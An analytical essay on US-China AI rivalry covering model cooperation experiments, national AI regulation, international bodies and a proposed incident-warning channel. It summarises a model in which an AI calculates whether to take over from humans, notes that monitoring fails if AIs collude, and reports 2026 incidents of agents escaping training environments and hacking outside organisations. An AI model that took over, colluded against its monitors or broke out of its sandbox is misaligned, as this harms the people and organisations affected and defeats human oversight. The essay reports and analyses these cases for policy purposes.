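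Researchers have paired American and Chinese models in simple games and in business negotiations. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, play 38 games with one another. The models behaved similarly in coordination games but very differently in games where a player can gain by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, the widest gap was between models from two American companies. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time.

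These tendencies also changed between versions. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across OpenAI's small models, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Gemini Flash models. A state that had learned to trust a rival's system might therefore have to reassess that trust after an update. Even a record of cooperation could mislead, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in the first nine rounds but always cheated in the tenth and last, when its opponent could no longer retaliate.

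American and Chinese models nearly always reached a deal in business negotiations. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts, with only the buyer knowing how high demand would be. Of 9,840 negotiations, including those between models from the same company, 98.9% ended in agreement. Bargaining took about three rounds, while theory predicted 1.25. At the discount rates in the experiment, the delay cost 21% to 34% of the possible gains. Alibaba's strongest model kept 27% of the gains when it sold to another company's model, compared with 48% for Google's.

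This setting favours agreement, because neither side could take the goods by force and contracts were binding once both had accepted them. Simulated drivers in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) failed to agree in 330 of 1,080 negotiations. Escalating arguments occurred in all of the failed negotiations but in only 2.7% of the successful ones.

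The board game Diplomacy is closer to international politics, since seven powers negotiate and can break any promise. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tested American and Chinese models, one at a time, against six copies of a model from the French company Mistral. When the players could not talk, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.1 points more than Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. When they could, its lead shrank to 0.65 points, which may have been chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory. If so, even promises that nobody enforces can restrain a model. More aggressive prompts also made one Mistral model less passive, reducing the share of its orders that left units in place from 59% to 24%.

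*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested what happens when promises become enforceable. The six models it tested consistently cheated in one-off dilemmas. In one of these games, two cooperators get 2 each, two cheaters get 1 each, and a player who cheats a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If a contract makes the cheater pay the cooperator 2, cheating a cooperator earns only 1, which is less than the 2 each player gets when both cooperate.

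Tewolde and colleagues found that contracts with such payments were among the most effective ways to produce cooperation. Trusted mediators, which choose moves for the players who sign up, also worked well. The models could remain as selfish as before, because the new rules made cooperation profitable. States have no court that can reliably collect such payments. But the models in the nuclear benchmark seemed to favour attaching conditions. When Jensen and colleagues let them reject the listed answers to some arms-control questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 responses and proposed conditional cooperation each time.

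### One system or several

A single shared AI system may seem safer than rival systems that could end up fighting, and some people have proposed that states build one jointly. In the preface to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014; 2015 edition), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard calls his design "collectivist and intrusive" and admits that it conflicts with his somewhat libertarian instincts. But he feared that a libertarian approach would make AI systems compete, which could endanger people, and that safety constraints on the competitors would be hard to enforce.

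His book illustrates the danger on each side with a story. In one, a company gives everyone an electronic companion connected to a single server. The server learns how people influence one another in more detail than any human could understand, and the chief executive tells it to maximise profits. In the other, a chess machine decides to smash an opposing machine that might beat it.

Supporters of several independent AI systems worry most about the power that a single system would give its controllers. If the controllers abused that power, nobody else would have a comparable system to resist them with. Countries that relied on the system would also have no alternative if they lost access. With several suppliers, a government can switch, and each system can check the others' work.

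Independent systems also make different mistakes. Suppose each of five warning systems has a 10% chance of mistaking a satellite launch for an attack, and a government retaliates only when all five agree. If their errors are independent, the chance of a mistaken retaliation is 0.001%. If all five are copies of one model and make the same errors, the chance is 10%. When Jensen and colleagues asked existing models questions about crises, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models gave significantly different patterns of answers.

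Several systems could also preserve different values. People disagree about religion, family and the limits of free speech, and a single system would have to settle many of these questions for everyone. If its answers were wrong, people might have no other system to compare them with. Hammond and colleagues, who mostly write about risks, acknowledge that many systems could spread the benefits of AI more evenly, withstand failures better and offer new ways to solve alignment problems.

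Variety protects people when several systems must agree before anyone acts, but it endangers them when any one system can do irreversible harm. If the five warning systems belong to five states and each can start a war alone, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 41%. Having many developers also does not guarantee a variety of values, since American and Chinese models already give similar answers to most moral questions.

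Independent systems may also cooperate against the people they are supposed to serve. After German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, according to research that Hammond and colleagues cite. Many proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on one system to monitor another, and those proposals would fail if the two systems colluded.

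*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI system that has no concern for people and can either accept human control or take over. Under human control, it earns one unit in each period and faces a 1% chance that people will shut it down. It values each period 1% less than the one before, so it expects about 50 units in total. If it takes over, it expects 99 units minus whatever it loses in the process, so it is better off taking over if it would lose less than about 49. A rival system that helped people resist could prevent a takeover by raising the expected loss above that level, while one that joined the takeover would lower the loss. Saklakov notes that two such systems might compete or cooperate against humans, but does not calculate which is more likely.

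People could lose influence even if the AI systems remained rivals and nobody planned a takeover. Hammond and colleagues expect systems that act on their own to have an advantage over those that wait for human approval. A state that required human approval for every decision could therefore fall behind one that did not, so both would have a reason to delegate more to AI. The systems might then keep each other in check while people had little say in what the systems did. A balance of power mainly protects those who can bargain or fight, and people might no longer be able to do either.

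A shared AI system would not prevent conflict unless states also shared control of it, because rival governments could give their copies opposing orders. Unified control would remove that rivalry but create the concentration of power feared by those who favor having several systems. States could reduce the risk of shared errors by putting several independently built models under joint control and requiring the models to agree before any of them takes a dangerous action. States would still have to decide who could overrule the models, and how other countries could remove those people if they abused their position.

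## Separate national rules and competing international bodies

National laws can also cause AI systems to differ between countries. The European Union, the United States and China each have rules for advanced models, and a company that sells a model in all three places has to satisfy governments with different concerns. International bodies could make the rules more alike, but several now compete to do this, and the United States and China lead two of the newest.

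### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose an American company is about to train a model called Heron and plans to release it in the EU, the United States and China on 1 September. Training will take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company expects Heron to hold conversations, write software and find security flaws.

The EU's duties begin first. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as a source of "systemic risk" (CSET, 2025). Heron will pass that threshold a thirtieth of the way through its training. Under the amended text of the European Commission's *Article 52*, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this will happen. If it commits to the training run on 1 March, the notice is due by 15 March, months before anyone can test what Heron can do. The company may argue that Heron is harmless despite its size, but the Commission decides whether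 to accept that argument.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act then requires the company to test Heron, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to reduce the risks it finds. The company must also secure the model and its servers against intruders and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail, and regulators presume that a company following the code is obeying the law. The company must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It sets its own limits on acceptable risk, writes them down in advance, and adds safeguards until Heron is within them.

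Before 1 September, a company that has signed the code sends the Commission's AI Office a report on Heron's risks. According to the law firm BCLP, if Heron later causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the company must report it within two days. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic supported the code in 2025, but Meta refused to sign it. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies with the law in some other way.

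Other duties have little to do with preventing catastrophe. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a copyright policy and a public summary of the training material. Heron's chatbot must also tell users that they are talking to an AI, and its output must carry marks that other software can detect.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, changes little for Heron itself. It mainly helps companies that build "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, by giving them more time to comply. The European Commission announced that they now have until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 if the AI is part of a regulated product. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. It left the duties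 on frontier developers in place, and enforcement of those duties began on 2 August 2026.

Since then the AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to a model, order changes, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August. By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recorded, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers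 complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

In the United States, whether the executive order of June 2026 covers Heron depends on the model's cyber capability rather than its training compute. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified test of this capability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". If Heron qualifies, the company may give the government up to 30 days of access before release, starting on 2 August at the earliest, or it may decline. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by attributing American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this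 innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

It is hard to tell what the government would do with Heron in those 30 days. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not directly mention testing, and that the only purpose it gives for the access is to identify which models are covered. CAISI has its own agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but its parent agency has only a consultative role in the new scheme. The administration finished the details in August and kept them secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

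Some observers doubt that the scheme is really voluntary. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls it a licensing system in all but name. The government also temporarily withdrew two Anthropic models in the summer of 2026, which would give a company reason to hesitate before refusing to take part.

China's rules depend mainly on who an AI service might influence. Heron's public chatbot would very probably count as a service that could sway opinion, so it would need the security assessment and algorithm registration that Pan and Xu describe. The company would also have to check the training data and the answers against "core socialist values". According to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), China also has rules on labelling AI-generated content and a separate AI Safety Governance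 Framework with guidelines on loss of control.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings Heron under the rules | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Result on a classified test of cyber skills | A public service that could influence opinion |
| Before release | Notice, risk assessment and report | Up to 30 days of government access, if the company agrees | Security assessment and registration |
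| Official approval | Not required, but the AI Office can order changes | Not required by the order | Required |
| Main concern | Large-scale harm, including loss of control | Attacks on computer networks | Political and social content |

Because the three governments base their rules on different properties, a dangerous model could escape some of them. A specialised hacking model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might be a covered model in the United States but would fall below the EU's automatic threshold, although the Commission could still designate it. China's rules for public services might not apply if only a few engineers used the model. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. A company could therefore use a very capable system internally for some time before the EU required a full assessment.

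### Where the duties conflict

Most of Heron's duties add work but don't conflict with one another. The company can notify the EU in March, then file its Chinese registration, and open the model to American officials in August. It can use the same hacking tests in its EU report and in its work with CAISI. If the EU and China accept the same technical format, a single hidden mark could also satisfy both sets of labelling rules. Meeting all these duties takes money and staff time, which a large developer can spare more easily than a small one.

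American and EU rules could conflict over who may examine Heron. The AI Office may demand access to the model for an evaluation, but Conner lists as an open question whether the unpublished American framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the company would have to defy either the AI Office or the American government, or keep Heron out of Europe. The secrecy of the American test creates a similar problem. If federal officials told the company that Heron could break into a power grid, it would have a strong reason to include this in its EU risk report, but might not be allowed to disclose a classified result.

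The rules on political content conflict only if the company offers everyone the same version of Heron. A Chinese service that refused to discuss detention camps in Xinjiang could pass its assessment in Beijing, but in Europe the same refusals would look like a threat to the rights the AI Act is meant to protect. The company can avoid the conflict by giving Chinese users a filtered service, since each law applies to what the company offers in that territory. This is harder with an open-weight model, because users everywhere download the same file.

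### Different systems or different paperwork

CSET doubts that developers will train separate models for different jurisdictions, because a model above the EU's threshold costs so much to train. If CSET is right, a safeguard that the company adds to Heron to comply with EU law would also protect people in Ohio or Jakarta, and the law would make the world's AI systems more alike.

This argument is convincing for the expensive first stage of training but less so for what comes after it. In an experiment by Waight and colleagues, a little extra training changed an old model's political answers, which suggests that a developer could make national versions of a finished model quite cheaply. The developer could also leave the model unchanged and put a different filter in front of it in each country, as DeepSeek's website appears to do.

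Chinese law provides the best evidence that rules can change AI systems themselves. CAISI, which can run DeepSeek's models without the website's filter, found Chinese Communist Party narratives in their answers, so at least some of the censorship is in the weights. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation caused it.

European rules are mostly about procedure, so their effect depends on what companies find by following them. A company that already tests for biological and cyber risks may only have to report its results in a new format. But CSET cites a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as terrorism. A company that had never run such tests might discover something it felt obliged to fix. Two companies could still release very different systems under the same law, because one may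 set a stricter limit on acceptable risk. Public scrutiny is unlikely to remove this difference, because signatories need to publish summaries of their safety reports only if a model could be riskier than those already on the European market, and only as far as this helps to assess or reduce the risk.

The American access scheme does not by itself require any change to a model. It could delay a release or lead officials to ask privately for a fix, but as long as the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the government has had a model changed.

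So far, rules about content have probably changed AI systems, while the clearest effect of rules about safety procedures has been more documents. This could change quickly, since the AI Office has had its powers only since August 2026. Researchers could test for changes by sending the same dangerous or political requests to a model through its European, American and Chinese services, and then directly to the model outside those services. Any differences that disappeared when the model was used directly would come from filters. To learn whether a law had improved safety everywhere, researchers would also need to compare versions of the model from before and after the law took effect.

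The timing of these duties matters as much to the AI race as their content. If European testing delayed Heron by a month in every market, a rival that did not sell in Europe would gain a month. If the company released Heron in the United States first, it would lose no time to rivals, but Americans would use the model before the European checks were complete.

### The international bodies

Five international efforts are especially relevant to these differences.

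| Body | Members | Legal force | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states | None; a forum for discussion | Exchange of views on access, safety and human rights |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 29 founding signatories, including China | Founded by an international agreement | Cooperation on AI development and governance |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the United States | Non-binding declaration | Secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and minerals |
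| G7 | Seven large advanced economies, with the EU taking part | Political commitments | Joint positions, recently on child safety and supply chains |
| Council of Europe convention | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | Binding once in force | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law |

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it, and a new UN scientific panel supplied the evidence. At a later expert meeting described by Tanner and colleagues, several participants saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for poorer countries to shape global rules, while others found the discussion abstract. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet provided for any after that.

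Ten days after the Geneva meeting began, governments signed the agreement to create WAICO. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the agreement aims for AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as a response to a call from the Global South. According to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), the signatories include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai. It is too new to have a record, and its members' shared wish for "fair" AI does not oblige them to change their domestic rules.

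Pax Silica deals more with hardware than with how models behave. The US State Department launched it in December 2025, and ten more partners joined at a summit in June 2026: the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Greece, Kazakhstan and five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Panama and El Salvador). The department then invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. One plan is to speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals by certifying their origin, starting with Panama's ports. Such a system could one day help governments track AI chips, but its stated aim is faster trade among partners.

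The G7 met at Évian in France in the same month, and its leaders had a working lunch with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The leaders adopted nine declarations. In the one with the most detail on AI, which concerned children, they called for systems suited to the user's age and rules that work across advanced economies. The leaders' texts did not mention the G7's own scheme for company reporting.

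The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. As of 23 October 2026, the EU was the only party to have ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that five states must ratify the convention, including at least three Council of Europe members. It takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it cannot do so before February 2027.

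Even then, the convention will allow members to differ. The text published by the Council of the EU (2024) applies fully to public authorities and anyone acting for them, but each party chooses how to deal with other private actors. Norway has promised to apply the convention's principles to companies, Ukraine has said it will use other measures, and the EU will rely on the AI Act. The convention also leaves out national security, which covers many of the systems that rival states fear most.

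Many governments take part in more than one of these initiatives, so countries do not divide neatly into two blocs. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, and its president praised China's leadership of the new organisation. Brazil is a founding member of WAICO, and France invited it to take part in the G7 discussions at Évian. Germany belongs to both the G7 and Pax Silica. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom are G7 members that have signed the Council of Europe convention. The EU takes part in the G7, has joined Pax Silica and has ratified the convention. El Salvador co-chaired the UN dialogue within two weeks of joining Pax Silica.

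The United States and China, which build nearly all frontier models, overlap much less, and the UN dialogue is the only one of the five bodies that includes both. The United States is in the G7, leads Pax Silica and signed the convention in 2024, while China leads WAICO and is in none of those three. The United States sent a senior adviser to speak at the UN dialogue, a level of representation that did not suggest it was ready to bargain.

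### One institution or many

Whether this patchwork does harm depends partly on what a single institution would be like. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares the two arrangements, using lessons from trade, environmental and security agreements. A central body can have more political influence and prevent contradictory decisions. It also saves governments the expense of attending many meetings, which matters most to small countries. But it may be slow to respond to new technology, and if it is badly designed, everyone is stuck with it. It also has to choose between broad membership and strict rules, which drive some states away.

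When there are many international bodies, a state can choose whichever suits it best. This may help governments get around a deadlock or let them avoid rules they dislike. Cihon, Maas and Kemp thought a well-designed central institution could be better than fragmentation, but a poor one that governments could not easily replace might be worse.

Events in 2026 illustrate several of these drawbacks. In the week of 6 July, Geneva hosted the UN dialogue, an AI summit run by the UN's telecommunications agency and a forum on the information society. China's conference in Shanghai began a week later. A ministry with two AI specialists could not have followed all four properly. To attract a broad membership, negotiators of the Council of Europe convention let each party decide how to treat companies, yet only one party had ratified it after two years.

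The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* advises people to stop waiting for global rules. It argues that governance will develop from how banks, hospitals, drug laboratories and cities use AI, and that one set of rules cannot suit them all. That is plausible for a loan-scoring program, where a mistake mostly hurts people in the country that chose the rules, but less convincing for a model that can attack foreign networks or escape its developer's control. The article limits its argument to the adoption of AI and excludes infrastructure such as chips and data centres, so it largely leaves out the most dangerous part of the race.

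Others think the fragmentation is shallower than it looks. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) reports that he and his colleagues at Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). They expected to find opposed blocs, but organisations with very different members had independently arrived at similar priorities, such as accountability, data protection, security cooperation and help for workers.

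Turbov uses the term "functional equivalence" for different rules that achieve the same result. On transparency, for example, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials who keep the final say over decisions made with AI. ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. He argues that all three approaches let people examine and challenge a decision, so governments should compare results and stop demanding identical rules. Cooperation could begin with health, climate or cybersecurity before governments reach a comprehensive agreement.

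The finding weakens the claim that the world is splitting into two camps with incompatible values. It is weaker evidence on whether national rules work together, because the documents come from international organisations, whose members usually have to agree on a text and may choose words vague enough for everyone to accept. National laws are more specific, and Heron's three regimes are not functionally equivalent. The EU would assess loss of control, the American test covers cyber skills, and China's compulsory assessment concentrates on content. A government could therefore be wrong to assume that another's assessment had covered its own main concern.

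Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh draw the opposite conclusion from the spread of separate efforts and want a global system centred on the UN. Their November 2025 report came from a programme of the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-hosted organisation, and appeared in a research archive a year later. They argue that national regulation cannot contain a technology whose effects cross borders, and that countries with less money and expertise need a say in the rules. They also blame export controls and a zero-sum attitude for reducing the scope for cooperation.

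As evidence of urgency, the report cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Part of that increase must reflect wider use of AI and greater press attention, so it does not measure how much more dangerous AI systems became. The point about borders has better support. In November 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, warned that incidents such as the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, are often international and likely to happen again.

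Critics could read the proposal as a Chinese attempt to move decisions to where Washington has less influence, since many of the contributors work for Chinese companies and state institutions, and the report praises Beijing's initiatives. But Ó hÉigeartaigh works at Cambridge and now also chairs the scientific panel advising the EU on enforcing the AI Act, so the wish for a central framework is not only Chinese. Beijing's conduct is also ambiguous, because it supports the UN in principle while building its own organisation, WAICO, in Shanghai. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing, called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, which suggests he does not see it as a rival to the UN.

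A UN-centred system would include both the United States and China, but neither has to accept what the others decide. An agreement between just those two could move faster, but it would leave out almost everyone affected by the results. After the Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November 2026, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN at once. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that working with the new Congress would take time. China belongs to the G20 and the UN, but not to the G7.

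## Sharing warnings and scientific evidence between states

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They can do this without having the same laws, and perhaps without much trust, but they have to agree on which incidents call for a warning. Governments also share knowledge more slowly, through scientific reports written for many countries. These reports can bring governments closer to agreement on the dangers of AI, but they reveal little about a rival's laboratories.

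### The US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in May 2024, but did not hold another for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds this gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department had led the American side in official AI talks and concentrated on security and technology governance. China seemed to see the talks more as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate.

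When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed that their governments should talk about AI again. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Relations had improved little by 8 September, when three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. Beijing called the accusation groundless. Twelve days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for trade negotiations. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the United States had by then proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry counted the AI talks in that round of negotiations as the first session of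 the new dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

The presidents approved the plan at their Washington summit a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are almost identical. Both set up a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. In the White House text, the subject is "super intelligence" and the next exchange is due "by November 2026", while in the Chinese text the subject is AI and the exchange is due "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced an agreement between the two sides to use "super intelligence", Trump's term, but Beijing's text did not adopt it. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026)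 reports that the governments separately agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications.

Beijing did not want the dialogue to replace wider talks. Asked on 28 September whether it would be enough to govern AI globally, a foreign ministry spokesperson answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) records. The clearest account of what China wanted from the November session came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue") lists three subjects:

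- common categories and levels of AI risk, including a definition of "major risk";
- rules for the incident channel, covering what to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a side fails to report;
- a place for AI in wider exchanges between the two countries, with more countries taking part.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command. He did not mention penalties for failing to report. Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more cautious the same day. He described technical-level conversations in which each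 side had heard the other's view, and he had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, and later that no major operation should begin without a human being involved. The three statements, all quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), are not equivalent. If a general approved an attack and AI-controlled drones then chose their own targets, the operation would satisfy the third statement but violate the first. Any of the three would go further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should control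 decisions to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had expected the Shenzhen summit to advance the dialogue, so the leaders' meeting may have replaced the session. Alternatively, officials may have met privately. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The governments have still not said publicly who will staff the incident channel, which incidents it covers or what a government must do when it receives a warning.

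### An incident channel, step by step

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 could serve as test cases for such a channel. In July a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked into OpenAI and Hugging Face. Lim and Kok put the number of agents at 700. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) adds that Anthropic later found its models had compromised three other organisations that month, and that models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also exceeded the intended limits of safety tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic traced its own cases to a misconfiguration that connected the models to the real internet, although they had been told they were in a simulation.

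None of these accounts suggests that a government ordered the break-ins. But suppose one of the OpenAI agents' targets in July had been a hospital network in Shanghai.

The hospital would probably see an intruder before OpenAI knew that its test had gone wrong, but it might not be able to tell whether the intruder was a criminal, an American agency or a runaway test. Developers can take a long time to find such incidents, and Anthropic identified its own only in a later review. The sending side cannot use an incident channel to warn about an incident it has not noticed.

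Someone then has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. If the rule covers only threats to national security, as in the American proposal of 20 September, a model's break-in at one hospital might not count. Yuyuan Tantian's list would have the two sides report models that escape or that nobody can control, which would include the break-in even if the model had done no damage. A low threshold could produce too many warnings, since at least four developers had such incidents in 2026. Under a very high threshold, the Americans would not report small break-ins that Chinese officials might mistake for attacks. A workable rule might require a warning whenever a model enters a system in the other country without permission, or whenever its developer cannot stop it.

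To send a warning, OpenAI would have to tell the US government, which would then tell Beijing. Lim and Kok call the plan's omission of private companies a gap. A company might hesitate to report a failure that could lead to lawsuits or new rules, though some American companies have promised to share alerts about serious incidents under the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration of November 2026. It is also unclear which US agency would send the message. Bessent's Treasury has led the American talks, but a different agency tests AI models. The Chinese side is equally unclear. In October, a reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* ("When will the first meeting of the US-China AI dialogue take place?") reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson referred the question to "the competent department".

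The hospital's defenders would need to know when the test began, which of their systems the agents had reached, whether any agents were still active and how to recognise them, but not how capable the model was. The hardest question is whether to disclose the flaw that let the agents in. If the same software runs in thousands of other networks, disclosing it would help China repair its own networks but also show it how to break into the others. Kyle Chan, a Brookings analyst quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

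After receiving a notice from the United States, Chinese officials could disconnect the affected machines, compare their records with the American account, ask questions and postpone any retaliation. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond to a notice, so one of them could mistake a technical event for an attack. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has warned similarly about cyber incidents involving AI.

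A channel between two countries would also miss some real cases. In June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. Australia is not part of the US-China channel, so it would have had to learn of the incident another way.

### How far a rival can believe an alert

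A government that launched a deliberate attack could also send an alert calling it an accident. The value of an alert therefore depends on how often each side reports its accidents and how often it lies.

Suppose Chinese officials find American AI agents in a government network. Before they hear anything, they think there is a 20% chance that Washington sent the agents deliberately. They also believe that Washington would report 90% of accidents, and would disguise 30% of its attacks as accidents. After an alert, the chance that they are facing an attack is

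(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 8%.

If no alert comes, the chance rises to 64%, because Washington would usually have reported an accident. Other assumptions give different results:

| Accidents reported | Attacks disguised as accidents | Chance of attack after an alert | Chance of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 8% | 64% |
| 50% | 30% | 13% | 26% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |

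In the last row, Chinese officials can't use the alert to tell an accident from an attack, because Washington is equally likely to send one after either. In the first row, both sides use the channel conscientiously, so an alert is reassuring. But officials may then be alarmed when no alert comes, even though the other government may be silent only because its company has not yet noticed the problem.

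The target should therefore be able to use the channel too. A government that found unexplained agents in a network could ask whether they came from a test, and the other side could check before either drew conclusions. The question would also prompt the developer to look for an incident it might otherwise have missed for weeks. But asking would reveal that the government had found the agents, which it might not want a real attacker to know.

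### Nuclear hotlines and accident notices

Commentators often compare the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The original hotline between Washington and Moscow was a teleprinter link that opened in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, diplomatic messages had taken hours to arrive. The hotline let leaders send messages quickly but did not require them to send any.

Two later agreements added duties to warn other states. Under a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Each could also request information about an unexplained incident. The second agreement followed the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The reactor exploded on 26 April, but the Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening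 of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected radiation. That September, governments adopted a convention requiring a state to warn any country that could be affected by a nuclear accident. The warning should include the time and place of the accident, its likely cause, the amount and type of radioactive material released, and the weather.

So far the US-China agreement resembles the 1963 hotline more than the 1971 and 1986 agreements. The two governments intend to open a line but have not published which incidents it would cover or what a message must contain. Yuyuan Tantian's proposal would move them closer to the later agreements.

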